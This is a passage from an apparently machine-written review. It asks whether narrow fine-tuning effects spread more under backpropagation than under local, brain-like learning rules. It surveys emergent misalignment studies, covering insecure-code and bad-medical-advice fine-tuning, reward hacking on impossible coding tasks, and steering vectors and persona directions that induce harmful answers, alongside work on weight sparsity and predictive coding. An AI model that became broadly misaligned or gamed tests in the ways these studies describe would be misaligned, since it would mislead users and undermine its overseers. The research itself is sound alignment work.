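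Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In language models, it differs from REINFORCE, the local rule described earlier, because the reward applies to the output and backpropagation then computes the update for every weight. The work on reward hacking therefore shows that the effects of narrow training can spread without example answers to copy, but it doesn't test a local rule.

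### Good behaviour spreads too

If emergent misalignment is one case of a general tendency for training effects to spread, good behaviour should spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risk, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. They devoted 5% of one model's reinforcement learning to these conversations and 95% to the standard mixture. They trained a comparison model on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computing.

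On new conversations of the kind used in training, the first model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406, a difference of 20.1 percentage points. The first model also did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of deception, reward hacking, health advice and other topics, and its average lead across all 53 was 9.1 points. Dividing 9.1 by 20.1 gives a spread of about 0.45, though the training covered 12 domains and so was hardly narrow.

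In a second, narrower experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and none of the tests concerned health. The model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average. On a test of whether models cheat when given impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The improvement on the misalignment questions from Betley and colleagues was small, from 0.840 to 0.877, and could have been due to chance.

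The control for this work resembles the one in which the insecure code was requested. Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. The trait-trained model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests, and the control model improved significantly on none. Exposure to the conversations was therefore not enough without rewarding the traits.

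Their last experiment bears most directly on the learning rule, although they designed it for another purpose. They fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning and one that had been through the beneficial-trait training. Averaging the two health tests and the three broader alignment tests gives an estimate of the spread for each model.

| Starting model | Fall in health scores | Fall in broader scores | Spread |
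|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.325 | 0.363 | 1.12 |
| After beneficial-trait training | 0.260 | 0.103 | 0.40 |

Both models learned from the same bad advice by gradient updates. The second still got much worse at health, but far less of the damage spread to other subjects. The first figure may be too high, since the health scores had less room to fall than the broader ones. It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the beneficial traits, because Jagadeesh and colleagues did not run this test on a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Either way, a model's starting weights can greatly change the spread even when the learning rule stays the same.

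### What distorts the measurement

Estimates of spread can depend heavily on how answers are scored. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers repeatedly, varying the judge model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so an estimate of spread could vary by a factor of three and a half without any change in the fine-tuned model.

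Short lists of questions add noise. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions with one answer to each, so a single misjudged answer moves the rate by 1.4 percentage points. Asking each question a hundred times makes its rate more precise, but doesn't make a list of eight questions representative of everything a user might ask.

The effect of training also varies greatly by question. Zhang and colleagues report harmlessness scores, from 0 to 100, for a Qwen coding model trained on insecure code. Its score fell from 100 to 78 on a question about its wish, but by only about one point on gender roles. A commenter on *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* worries about the reverse case, in which a model is misaligned on gender roles and little else, but its overall misalignment rate of 10% makes the problem look broad.

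A low score on the standard questions can also be misleading. When Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on insecure code, the average misalignment rate on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues was 0.00, but discrimination shifted by 0.18. Over all 104 combinations of model and dataset, scores on the eight questions tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed.

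The answer format also affects how much spread is measured, but not in the same way in every model. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in GPT-4o when it had to answer in Python or in JSON, a format for structured data. They concluded that misalignment is stronger when the answer looks like the training examples. In the Qwen coding model, however, the average harmlessness score fell by 9.0 points on the plain questions, 9.4 in the Python format and 2.1 in JSON. Testing in a single format could therefore overstate or understate the spread, depending on the model.

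Measuring spread also requires deciding what baseline to subtract, because fine-tuning on almost anything unusual seems to produce some answers that a judge will call misaligned. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on toilet humour. Neither dataset was harmful, but 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. Zhang and colleagues used human-written answers from a chemistry forum, and even the most upvoted ones led to some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted led to more. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, got a similar result from ordinary, benign datasets with a small Qwen model. When they read the answers, they found that the standard method had counted several kinds of answer that were not really emergent misalignment.

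A rate of 5% after training on bad advice may therefore have little to do with the advice being bad. The controls in Domingues and colleagues' benchmark had rates near zero, which is reassuring, but they used good answers to the same prompts, which are probably closer to what the model would have produced without fine-tuning. A stricter control would use harmless data that differs from the model's usual output as much as the harmful data does.

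Differences in response length can also distort measurements of spread. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice appeared to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The first result would have suggested that good advice spreads much more readily than bad advice, when much of the difference came from the length of the answers.

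### Changing the learning schedule

Researchers can also keep the same data and change how the model learns from it. The mildest change is to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the updates are at each stage of training. If some schedules led to a narrower solution, the model would learn the bad advice just as well but behave better elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such a case by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different step-size schedules. Some schedules reduced the step size smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training error and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest gap in alignment. They were therefore comparing spread between runs where the better-aligned one had learned the narrow task at least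 as well.

The largest gap between schedules was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only 1.5 to 4.1 points on sets of 200 and 320 questions. Cutting the larger sets down to 24 questions widened the gap again, to between 10 and 19 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise from using so few questions. Runs that learned the financial advice more thoroughly were generally worse on everything else, whichever schedule they used.

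For this model and dataset, then, the schedule made little difference to the spread, which is evidence against an easy fix within gradient training.

These experiments show that narrow training effects can spread far under gradient updates, with an estimated spread of 0.25 for GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and 0.40 to 1.12 for OpenAI's models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. None of the experiments included a matching copy trained with a different learning rule, so they do not show whether gradient updates cause the spread.

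## Counting which weights change, and why a small change can have broad effects

The case against backpropagation rests on the assumption that gradient training changes the whole network, even when the training covers only insecure code. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's weights before and after training. The result depends on the kind of training and on how they count changed weights.

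### How many weights move

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained language models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, so the assumption holds for the gradient. Yet each step left about 99% of the weights unchanged in the number format the model computes with.

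The reason is that bfloat16, the format used for the weights, keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, but a typical step in reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003. The training program also keeps a more precise copy of each weight, where small steps add up, so the rounded value changes after about 26 steps in the same direction. Counting the weights that change in one step therefore doesn't reliably show how many change over a whole training run.

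In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after whole runs of reinforcement learning, a term they use broadly enough to include methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. They treated a weight as unchanged if its values before and after differed by no more than 0.00001. By that standard, 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers.

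Two training runs that differed only in their random seed tended to change the same weights. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, so by chance 36.7% of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The actual overlap was 60.5%. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed before and freezing the rest. This produced almost the same model, with test scores as good or slightly better.

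These changed weights were few, but they were not in one place. Nearly every layer had a similar share of them.

The tolerance makes a large difference for some models and almost none for others, as Mukherjee and colleagues show in an appendix:

| Model and training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
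| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

A fixed tolerance works poorly for bfloat16 because the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, so the two kinds of training still differ under a better count. But most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they cite other work in which it mostly disappeared with 32-bit storage.

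Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that about 70% of the weights in one run stayed untouched throughout. But the gradients are dense when measured directly, so rounding seems a likelier explanation for why those weights didn't change. Rounding can't fully explain the pattern, though. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting weights on different data. In one block of layers, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected if the changes were independent. Something about the starting model steers the larger changes towards particular weights.

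The optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight updates, matters even more. In reinforcement learning on Qwen-3-8B, *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that the AdamW optimizer changed about 10% of the weights and plain gradient descent about 0.01%. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so a weight with a small gradient can still take a sizeable step. Both optimizers use gradients from backpropagation, yet AdamW changed about a thousand times as many weights. Avoiding backpropagation doesn't guarantee sparse changes either, since evolution strategies (covered in a later section) produce dense ones.

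The supervised figures are probably the relevant ones for emergent misalignment. Mukherjee and colleagues found that how closely the training data matched the model's own output mattered more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Insecure code and dangerous medical advice are far from what an aligned model would write, so ordinary fine-tuning on them probably changes most of the weights. The assumption is therefore roughly right in the case that matters most, but it is still unclear whether the number of changed weights is related to how far the effects of training spread.

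### How few numbers a lesson needs

Training can change every weight while adjusting very few independent numbers. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable values with which a model can learn it to some chosen standard. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured it by writing the model's weights as

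θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of original weights, z is a short list of d trainable numbers starting at zero, and P is a fixed random projection that turns z into a change to the full list of weights. Training adjusts only z. The experimenter tries different values of d and records the smallest that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

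RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 numbers to learn to tell whether two sentences are paraphrases. That result used a version of the method that also learns how much to change each layer; without this refinement, the model needed 322. The true minimum may be lower, because a random projection is unlikely to pick the best directions. But the 90% standard is lenient for a yes-or-no task, where guessing alone would give a good part of the score. Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that the number fell as a model's original training went on and tended to be lower for larger models.

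Later work trained far fewer parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. The low starting score may exaggerate the gain, because in a second comparison, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the model scored 88.2% on the same problems before training. In that comparison, training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

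Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, which is far too little to store what a course in arithmetic teaches, so the training must mostly have brought out abilities the model already had. Equally few numbers could bring out a harmful disposition if the original training had left one in the model.

Supervised training did worse when it could adjust equally few numbers, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on example answers has to learn all their details, whereas a reward indicates only which answers were right. Most datasets that produce emergent misalignment consist of example answers, so these results don't settle how small a misaligning update can be.

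### What a low-rank adapter changes

Most experiments on emergent misalignment in open models use low-rank adapters. *LoRA* (2021) introduced them as a cheap way to fine-tune large models. The method freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. The rank is r, and at rank 1 the adapter is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

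A rank-1 adapter makes a small update in terms of independent numbers, but it can change every connection in a weight matrix. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct represents each token with 5,120 numbers at each layer, so a square matrix of that width has about 26.2 million entries. A rank-1 adapter for that matrix consists of two vectors, A and B, with 5,120 trainable numbers each. Together they have 10,240 numbers, 0.04% as many as the matrix. The entry in row i and column j changes by A_i × B_j, so all 26.2 million entries change unless some of the adapter's numbers are exactly zero.

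The same formula gives the adapter's effect. With s_j(x) as the activity coming into the matrix on input x, the output of row i changes by

A_i × Σ_j B_j s_j(x)

The sum is a single number for each input, measuring how well the incoming activity matches B. The adapter then adds the fixed pattern A, scaled by that number. At the output of this matrix, the spread from x to another input x′ is therefore

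spread = Σ_j B_j s_j(x′) ÷ Σ_j B_j s_j(x)

Suppose B matches a pattern of activity that occurs only when the prompt is about programming. Every entry of the matrix has changed, but on other subjects the sum is zero, so the adapter does nothing. If B instead matches a pattern present in almost every prompt, the adapter adds A to the activity behind almost every answer. Both adapters have the same number of trainable values and change the same number of connections. A's effect on the answer depends on the later layers.

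For one pattern of activity, each local rule in the earlier calculation also makes a rank-1 change to the weight matrix, because it multiplies a signal at the receiving unit by the incoming activity. The change is sparse only if the signals are sparse. If 50 of 1,000 units are active on each side of a set of connections, a Hebbian rule changes 50 × 50 of the million connections, or 0.25%. If all units are active, it changes every connection. Whether an animal changes few synapses when it learns something therefore depends partly on how sparse its neural activity is.

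### Broad misalignment from small updates

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* reports a similar result in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, where adapters in one layer were enough to cause toxic answers. Restricting an update to one layer therefore does not reliably contain its effects.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the rank of their adapters while keeping the insecure-code data the same. They put adapters on all the linear layers of a Qwen2.5-32B model, so even the rank-1 version changed many matrices. The misalignment figures are the share of misaligned answers among all sampled answers to questions unrelated to code.

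| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Misalignment fell as the rank rose, though the models with higher ranks learned at least as much of the insecure coding. Dividing the misalignment rate by the insecure-code rate would give a spread above 7 at rank 1 and about 0.24 at rank 64. The insecure-code rates are too low and uneven for those ratios to mean much, but the spread is clearly smaller at higher ranks. Full fine-tuning, which could change every weight freely, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers. If a lesson spread because training changed every weight, full fine-tuning should have produced the most misalignment.

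Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. The easiest way to reduce the error is then to strengthen a harmful disposition that the model already represents and that makes insecure code more likely. With more capacity, they suggest, training can build a separate solution that doesn't change the model's behavior on other subjects.

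The result has limits. In the 14B and 7B models of the same family, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the 32B model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time, compared with 1% for good medical advice. So training all the weights can spread the effects of training widely or hardly at all, depending on the data.

Misalignment can even appear without any change to the weights. A steering vector is a fixed pattern added to a model's activity while it answers. It works like the adapter above when B matches every input equally. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky fitted such a vector on a single example to make a model produce one piece of harmful code. Adding the same vector while the model answered unrelated open-ended questions made harmful answers more likely. Cao, Lou and colleagues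 (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, took vectors from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and found that steering with them produced more harmful answers in all 16 categories tested. Their tests consist of harmful requests, so they measure willingness to comply more than misconduct on innocent questions.

The size of the effect varies a great deal. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from a misaligned model and added it to another model that shared only its original training. Misaligned answers rose to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. The vectors in *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* reproduced only part of what the adapters did. Nadaf (2026) reported the strongest result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Steering a Qwen2.5-14B model that had never been fine-tuned on harmful data produced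 up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of equal strength had no such effect.

Nadaf had found the directions before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The difference in activity therefore came from the description. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sports, and kept four main directions from each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between domains averaged 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random sets of directions. Models fine-tuned separately on bad advice about different subjects also shared a direction in their activity, with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for the comparison. A later section discusses what these directions represent.

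Nadaf restricted the model's activity in one intervention and its weight changes in another. Removing the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the restriction. A plausible reason is that many different weight changes can produce the same activity, so blocking some of them still leaves others that training can use.

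However, the successful intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour it was being trained on, so both the broad effect and the narrow learning collapsed, and the lesson was not confined to its narrow domain. Drake and Eberstadt tested a related intervention and found that steering a model away from the harmful direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%. Interfering with a shared direction clearly affects the spread, but does not always reduce it.

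Changing a few synapses could also have broad effects in a brain. If a programmer's bad habit strengthens only ten synapses, but all of them lead to neurons that help control how careful the programmer is in any task, the carelessness could spread well beyond programming. Sparse plasticity would protect against this only if it also tended to avoid neurons used in many tasks.

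## Swapping the learning rule in small networks

To test the learning rule fairly, an experimenter trains two identical copies of one network on the same examples, one by backpropagation and the other by a local rule, and compares them when they perform equally well on those examples. The experimenter also has to tune the learning rate separately for each rule, because a step size that suits one can be far too large for the other.

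Such tests are practical in small networks. The experiments below meet only some of these conditions, and most don't measure spread.

### Predictive coding and the bear

Predictive coding is a theory of how the cortex learns, and it also provides a way to train artificial networks. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate neurons signal the errors in those predictions. Learning from one example takes three steps:

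1. The program holds the input neurons at the stimulus and the output neurons at the correct answer.
2. The neurons in between change their activity until the total squared prediction error stops falling.
3. Each connection changes by the step size, times the activity at its sending end, times the prediction error at its receiving end.

Every signal in the last step is available at the connection, so the rule is local. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, call the principle prospective configuration. The activity first moves to the pattern that the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to consolidate that pattern. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activity changes as a result.

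The two methods are easy to compare because a predictive coding network gives the same outputs as an ordinary network with the same weights when its outputs are not held fixed. However, predictive coding needs feedback connections that match the forward ones. In these simulations, the two sets of connections start out equal and stay equal because both change by the same amount.

Song and colleagues explain the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. They model this with a network that has one input (the sight of the river), one hidden neuron and two outputs. Every weight starts at 1, so both predictions start at 1, and the correct answer is 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

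Backpropagation weakens the connection from the hidden neuron to the sound output. It also weakens the connection from the input to the hidden neuron. Both predictions use that connection, so the bear expects less salmon too.

Under predictive coding, the hidden activity h first settles where the total error

½ × [(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²]

is smallest, which is at h = 2/3. The network now predicts only 2/3 for the salmon, while the output neuron stays at 1. This exposes a positive error of 1/3, and the connection to the salmon output grows stronger to compensate. With a step size of 0.2, the first update works out as follows:

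| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Change in weight, sight to hidden | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Change in weight, hidden to sound | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| Change in weight, hidden to salmon | 0 | +0.04 |
| New prediction of sound | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| New prediction of salmon | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Fall in salmon ÷ fall in sound | 0.56 | 0.17 |

Backpropagation causes about three times as much unwanted change as predictive coding for each unit of useful change. The unwanted change is temporary, since both rules reach the correct answer with repeated updates. Before then, the salmon prediction drops as low as 0.76 under backpropagation and 0.93 under predictive coding.

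Song and colleagues measure this with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change the output needed and the change it made. If r is the correct output minus the current one and Δy is the actual change,

target alignment = (r · Δy) ÷ (|r| × |Δy|)

An alignment of 1 means the output moved straight towards the target. The first update in the bear's network has an alignment of 0.87 under backpropagation and 0.99 under predictive coding. In larger random networks, backpropagation's alignment fell with more layers, while predictive coding's stayed much higher. The learning rate had little effect on alignment.

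Target alignment therefore describes the path a network's predictions take during learning. That path matters to an animal because it may have to act at any moment while it learns. But comparing the two networks after they reach the same final fit would show no difference on this example, because both would then predict the salmon correctly.

### When predictive coding has the advantage

Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, worked out where the advantage comes from in linear networks. A weight change in one layer reaches the output only through the layers after it, and those layers distort it. Write M for the matrix that describes this distortion for a given layer (the product of all the later weights, times its own transpose). For small steps, the output then changes in proportion to

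backpropagation: Σ over layers of a × M r

predictive coding: Σ over layers of c × M S⁻¹ r

Here a is the squared length of the activity entering the layer, c is the overlap between that activity before and after settling, and S is the sum of all the M matrices. The factor S⁻¹ comes from the settling step. If c is the same in every layer, the sum becomes c × S S⁻¹ r = c × r, so the output moves straight towards the target. In the bear's network, c is 1 for the first layer of weights and 2/3 for the second, so the distortions nearly cancel.

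The advantage should be largest when the distortions are severe, as in deep networks, narrow networks, and networks whose weights amplify some directions far more than others. Training tends to make weights uneven in this way, so the last case is the most relevant to narrow fine-tuning, which always starts from a trained model. Oliviers and colleagues tested this case by rescaling random weights to make them uneven. Alignment fell for both rules unless they gave each layer of the predictive coding network its own learning rate.

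Their measurements with 512 units per layer show how much the starting weights matter:

| Starting weights | Hidden layers | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep activity at a steady size | 1 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Keep activity at a steady size | 8 | 0.990 | 0.711 |
| Keep activity at a steady size | 12 | 0.980 | 0.675 |
| Common default (Kaiming) | 1 | 0.972 | 0.896 |
| Common default (Kaiming) | 8 | 0.573 | 0.528 |
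| Common default (Kaiming) | 12 | 0.161 | 0.463 |

Under the default, activity shrinks from layer to layer, c varies widely and sometimes turns negative, and the cancellation fails. At 12 hidden layers, backpropagation has the better average.

The results also depend on the error measure. The figures above use squared error, while language models normally train with cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the right answer. When Oliviers and colleagues used cross-entropy to train a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, backpropagation scored 0.980 and standard predictive coding 0.952. Holding the output error fixed while the activity settled raised predictive coding's score to 1.000. But in a narrower network, predictive coding with the same change scored 0.90, just below backpropagation's 0.915.

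The predicted benefit carried over to nonlinear networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs. With learning rates tuned for each rule, predictive coding had 1.4 to 2.6 times less reconstruction error after 250 to 300 updates in all 18 set-ups. This is evidence that predictive coding learned faster, but the networks had not reached equal fit.

The same paper describes a limitation that is more relevant to spread. When a network learns from several examples at once, the update for each one disturbs the answers to the others, and standard predictive coding does nothing to reduce this. Oliviers and colleagues can remove the disturbance by multiplying each update by an additional matrix, but the rule is then no longer local. Spread is an effect of one input on another, so predictive coding's best-understood advantage does not apply to it.

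### Learning one task after another

Experiments on sequences of tasks address the question more directly, because they test inputs outside the task being trained. Song and colleagues trained small networks to classify pictures of clothing, switching between two tasks every four updates for a total of 84 updates. Each task involved five kinds of clothing, and both used the same five output neurons. With tuned learning rates, networks trained with predictive coding forgot less of the other task and relearned the current one better than networks trained with backpropagation.

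Another of their experiments resembles fine-tuning. Both copies started from the same network, trained with backpropagation to recognize ten kinds of clothing. At regular intervals the researchers shuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs, so each copy had to relearn those five and keep the rest. Predictive coding had a much lower average error, but that average covers all ten outputs throughout training, so it doesn't show whether predictive coding relearned the five shuffled outputs faster, preserved the other five better, or both. Only better preservation of the other five would mean that the effects of training spread less.

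In a third case, predictive coding spreads the effect of training further than backpropagation does. Song and colleagues modelled an experiment in which people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the opposite direction when it was red. Later, some people were given a trial that paired the red background with the push previously used for blue. Afterwards, their corrections on the blue background had changed too, although blue had not appeared in that trial.

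A small predictive coding network does the same. The familiar push activates the hidden neuron that represents the blue context, and learning then changes that neuron's connections. In the matching backpropagation network, the neuron stays inactive and its connections don't change, so no learning spreads to the blue context. Letting activity settle before changing connections can therefore keep learning one answer from disrupting another, but it can also spread learning to a context that wasn't present.

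Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2020), in *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity*, give stronger evidence that a local rule can reduce interference. In their networks, fixed feedback connections carry the output error directly to earlier layers and change the activity there. Each plastic connection then follows Oja's rule, a version of Hebbian learning that stops weights from growing without limit:

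Δw = α × (a × b − b² × w)

Here a is the activity on the sending side, b is the activity on the receiving side after feedback, and α sets how plastic the connection is.

The networks had to learn ten sine waves, either with the examples mixed together or one wave after another. A matched set of networks learned by gradient updates. The figures are mean squared errors at the end, with three plastic layers in each network:

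| Order of examples | Local rule | Gradient updates |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.00051 | 0.00057 |
| One wave at a time | 0.0068 | 0.069 |

The two rules did equally well on mixed examples, so a generally weaker learner is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference on sequences. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also found that each new wave changed the network's outputs for earlier waves much less under the local rule. This measure is close to the numerator of spread. On a sequence of handwritten characters, the difference was modest, with error rates of 2.7% and 3.4%.

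Before the test, however, the researchers used backpropagation over 20,000 practice episodes of the sine-wave problem to choose the local learner's starting weights, feedback weights and the plasticity of each connection. The gradient learner had similar preparation, but each learner ended up with its own starting weights, so the two differed in their representations as well as their learning rules. The result shows that local plasticity can protect earlier learning when the network has been prepared for it. Evolution might have prepared brains in this way, but a local rule in an arbitrary network would not have the same advantage.

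### A withdrawn result about visual cortex

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026) seemed to offer more direct support. Leutenegger trained one image-classifier architecture with four learning rules and compared its activity with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. The comparison measured, across all pairs of pictures, whether those that produced similar activity in the network also did so in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. After one pass through the training data, backpropagation had removed 90% of the similarity to V1. Predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a local rule that depends on which of two neurons fires first, kept about 70%.

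Leutenegger withdrew this finding in August 2026. A software defect had left part of the predictive coding and spike-timing networks in training mode while they processed the test pictures, which hid the changes the study was meant to measure. After the defect was fixed, the correlation with V1 fell by 0.040 under predictive coding, 0.031 under backpropagation and 0.018 under spike-timing plasticity.

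The repaired figures are poor evidence either way. Training barely changed the first layer of filters in the predictive coding version and never updated the third, so we can learn little about the learning rule from its result. A later correction reports that, under other reasonable analysis choices, the network trained by backpropagation is slightly more similar to V1 than the untrained one.

Even a sound result of this kind would not measure behavioural spread. Training that changed only a network's last layer could alter its answer to every picture without affecting the similarity between its early layers and V1. The early layers could also reorganise while later layers compensated, so that the network's answers hardly changed. The study also did not test narrow training, since the networks learned a broad classification task from scratch.

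### When other differences matter more

Brain-like learners usually differ from ordinary networks in several ways at once. The learner in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), for example, had a local rule, sparse wiring and sparse activity, in which only the most active 10% of units in each hidden layer respond. It learned handwritten digits two at a time and then had to recognise all ten. It stored up to 1,000 earlier examples and practised old digits alongside the new ones, a technique called replay.

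They then ran the same replay schedule on a backpropagation network of the same width and sparsity. Two additions to the schedule control which parts of the network can change. "Resting" keeps units that were just active inactive for the next input, and "isolation" restricts replay to connections that the current input does not use. The figures are final accuracies on all ten digits.

| Replay schedule | Local rule | Backpropagation |
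|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 85.4% | 91.7% |
| With isolation | 88.0% | 84.7% |
| With resting | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| With both | 91.6% | 92.1% |

With plain replay, the local learner retained less than the backpropagation network, though its results varied a lot between runs. When both used resting, the difference almost disappeared. Isolation alone helped the local learner but hurt the backpropagation network. Neither rule did better in every condition in the table. Choosing which units may respond can matter more than the learning rule.

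Without stored examples, the local learner scored 19.4%, about what a network would score if it could classify only the last two digits it was trained on. It reached 95.1% when trained on the same digits in mixed order. Local updates and sparse activity were therefore not enough to protect what it had learned.

On a harder task with colour photographs, an ordinary backpropagation network with replay scored slightly higher than the local learner, 42.8% to 42.3%. Zhang, Zhang and Xu gave that network the local learner's width, wiring and sparse activity in turn. Width and wiring made little difference, but sparse activity lowered its score by about three points, to 40.4%, which put the local learner 1.9 points ahead. They concluded that dense activity explained backpropagation's original lead and that no gap remained to attribute to the learning rule. The local learner's lead is somewhat larger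 than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 1.5 points for backpropagation and 0.6 for the local learner), but it comes from only three runs of each.

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, gives a stronger reason for caution about crediting a local rule. One of the systems Cheng tested combined Hebbian learning with sparse activity and retained sequences of digit tasks fairly well, at 80.85% accuracy. When Cheng froze the Hebbian weights at their random starting values, accuracy rose slightly, to 81.95%, which means that Hebbian learning contributed nothing useful and the retention came from other parts of the system.

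Cheng's explanation is that stable Hebbian rules tend to find the directions in which inputs vary most, which may not be those that distinguish tasks. With 1,024 hidden units and 80 active at a time, random features already offer far more distinct patterns than ten digits require. The control has no backpropagation version, so we can't use it to rank the two rules, but it shows why an experiment with a local learner needs a copy of the network with plasticity switched off.

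Cheng attributes forgetting mainly to architecture. Plain gradient training on the digit sequence reached 18.7% accuracy, almost the same as the local learner without replay. A hypernetwork, which uses a signal identifying the current task to generate the weights of another network, reached 98.8% with no forgetting. Giving it the wrong task signal cut accuracy by 97.6 points, so it relied on that signal. But the hypernetwork was trained on all the tasks jointly, while the plain network learned them one at a time, and that difference alone could explain much of the gap.

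### The same algorithm in different neurons

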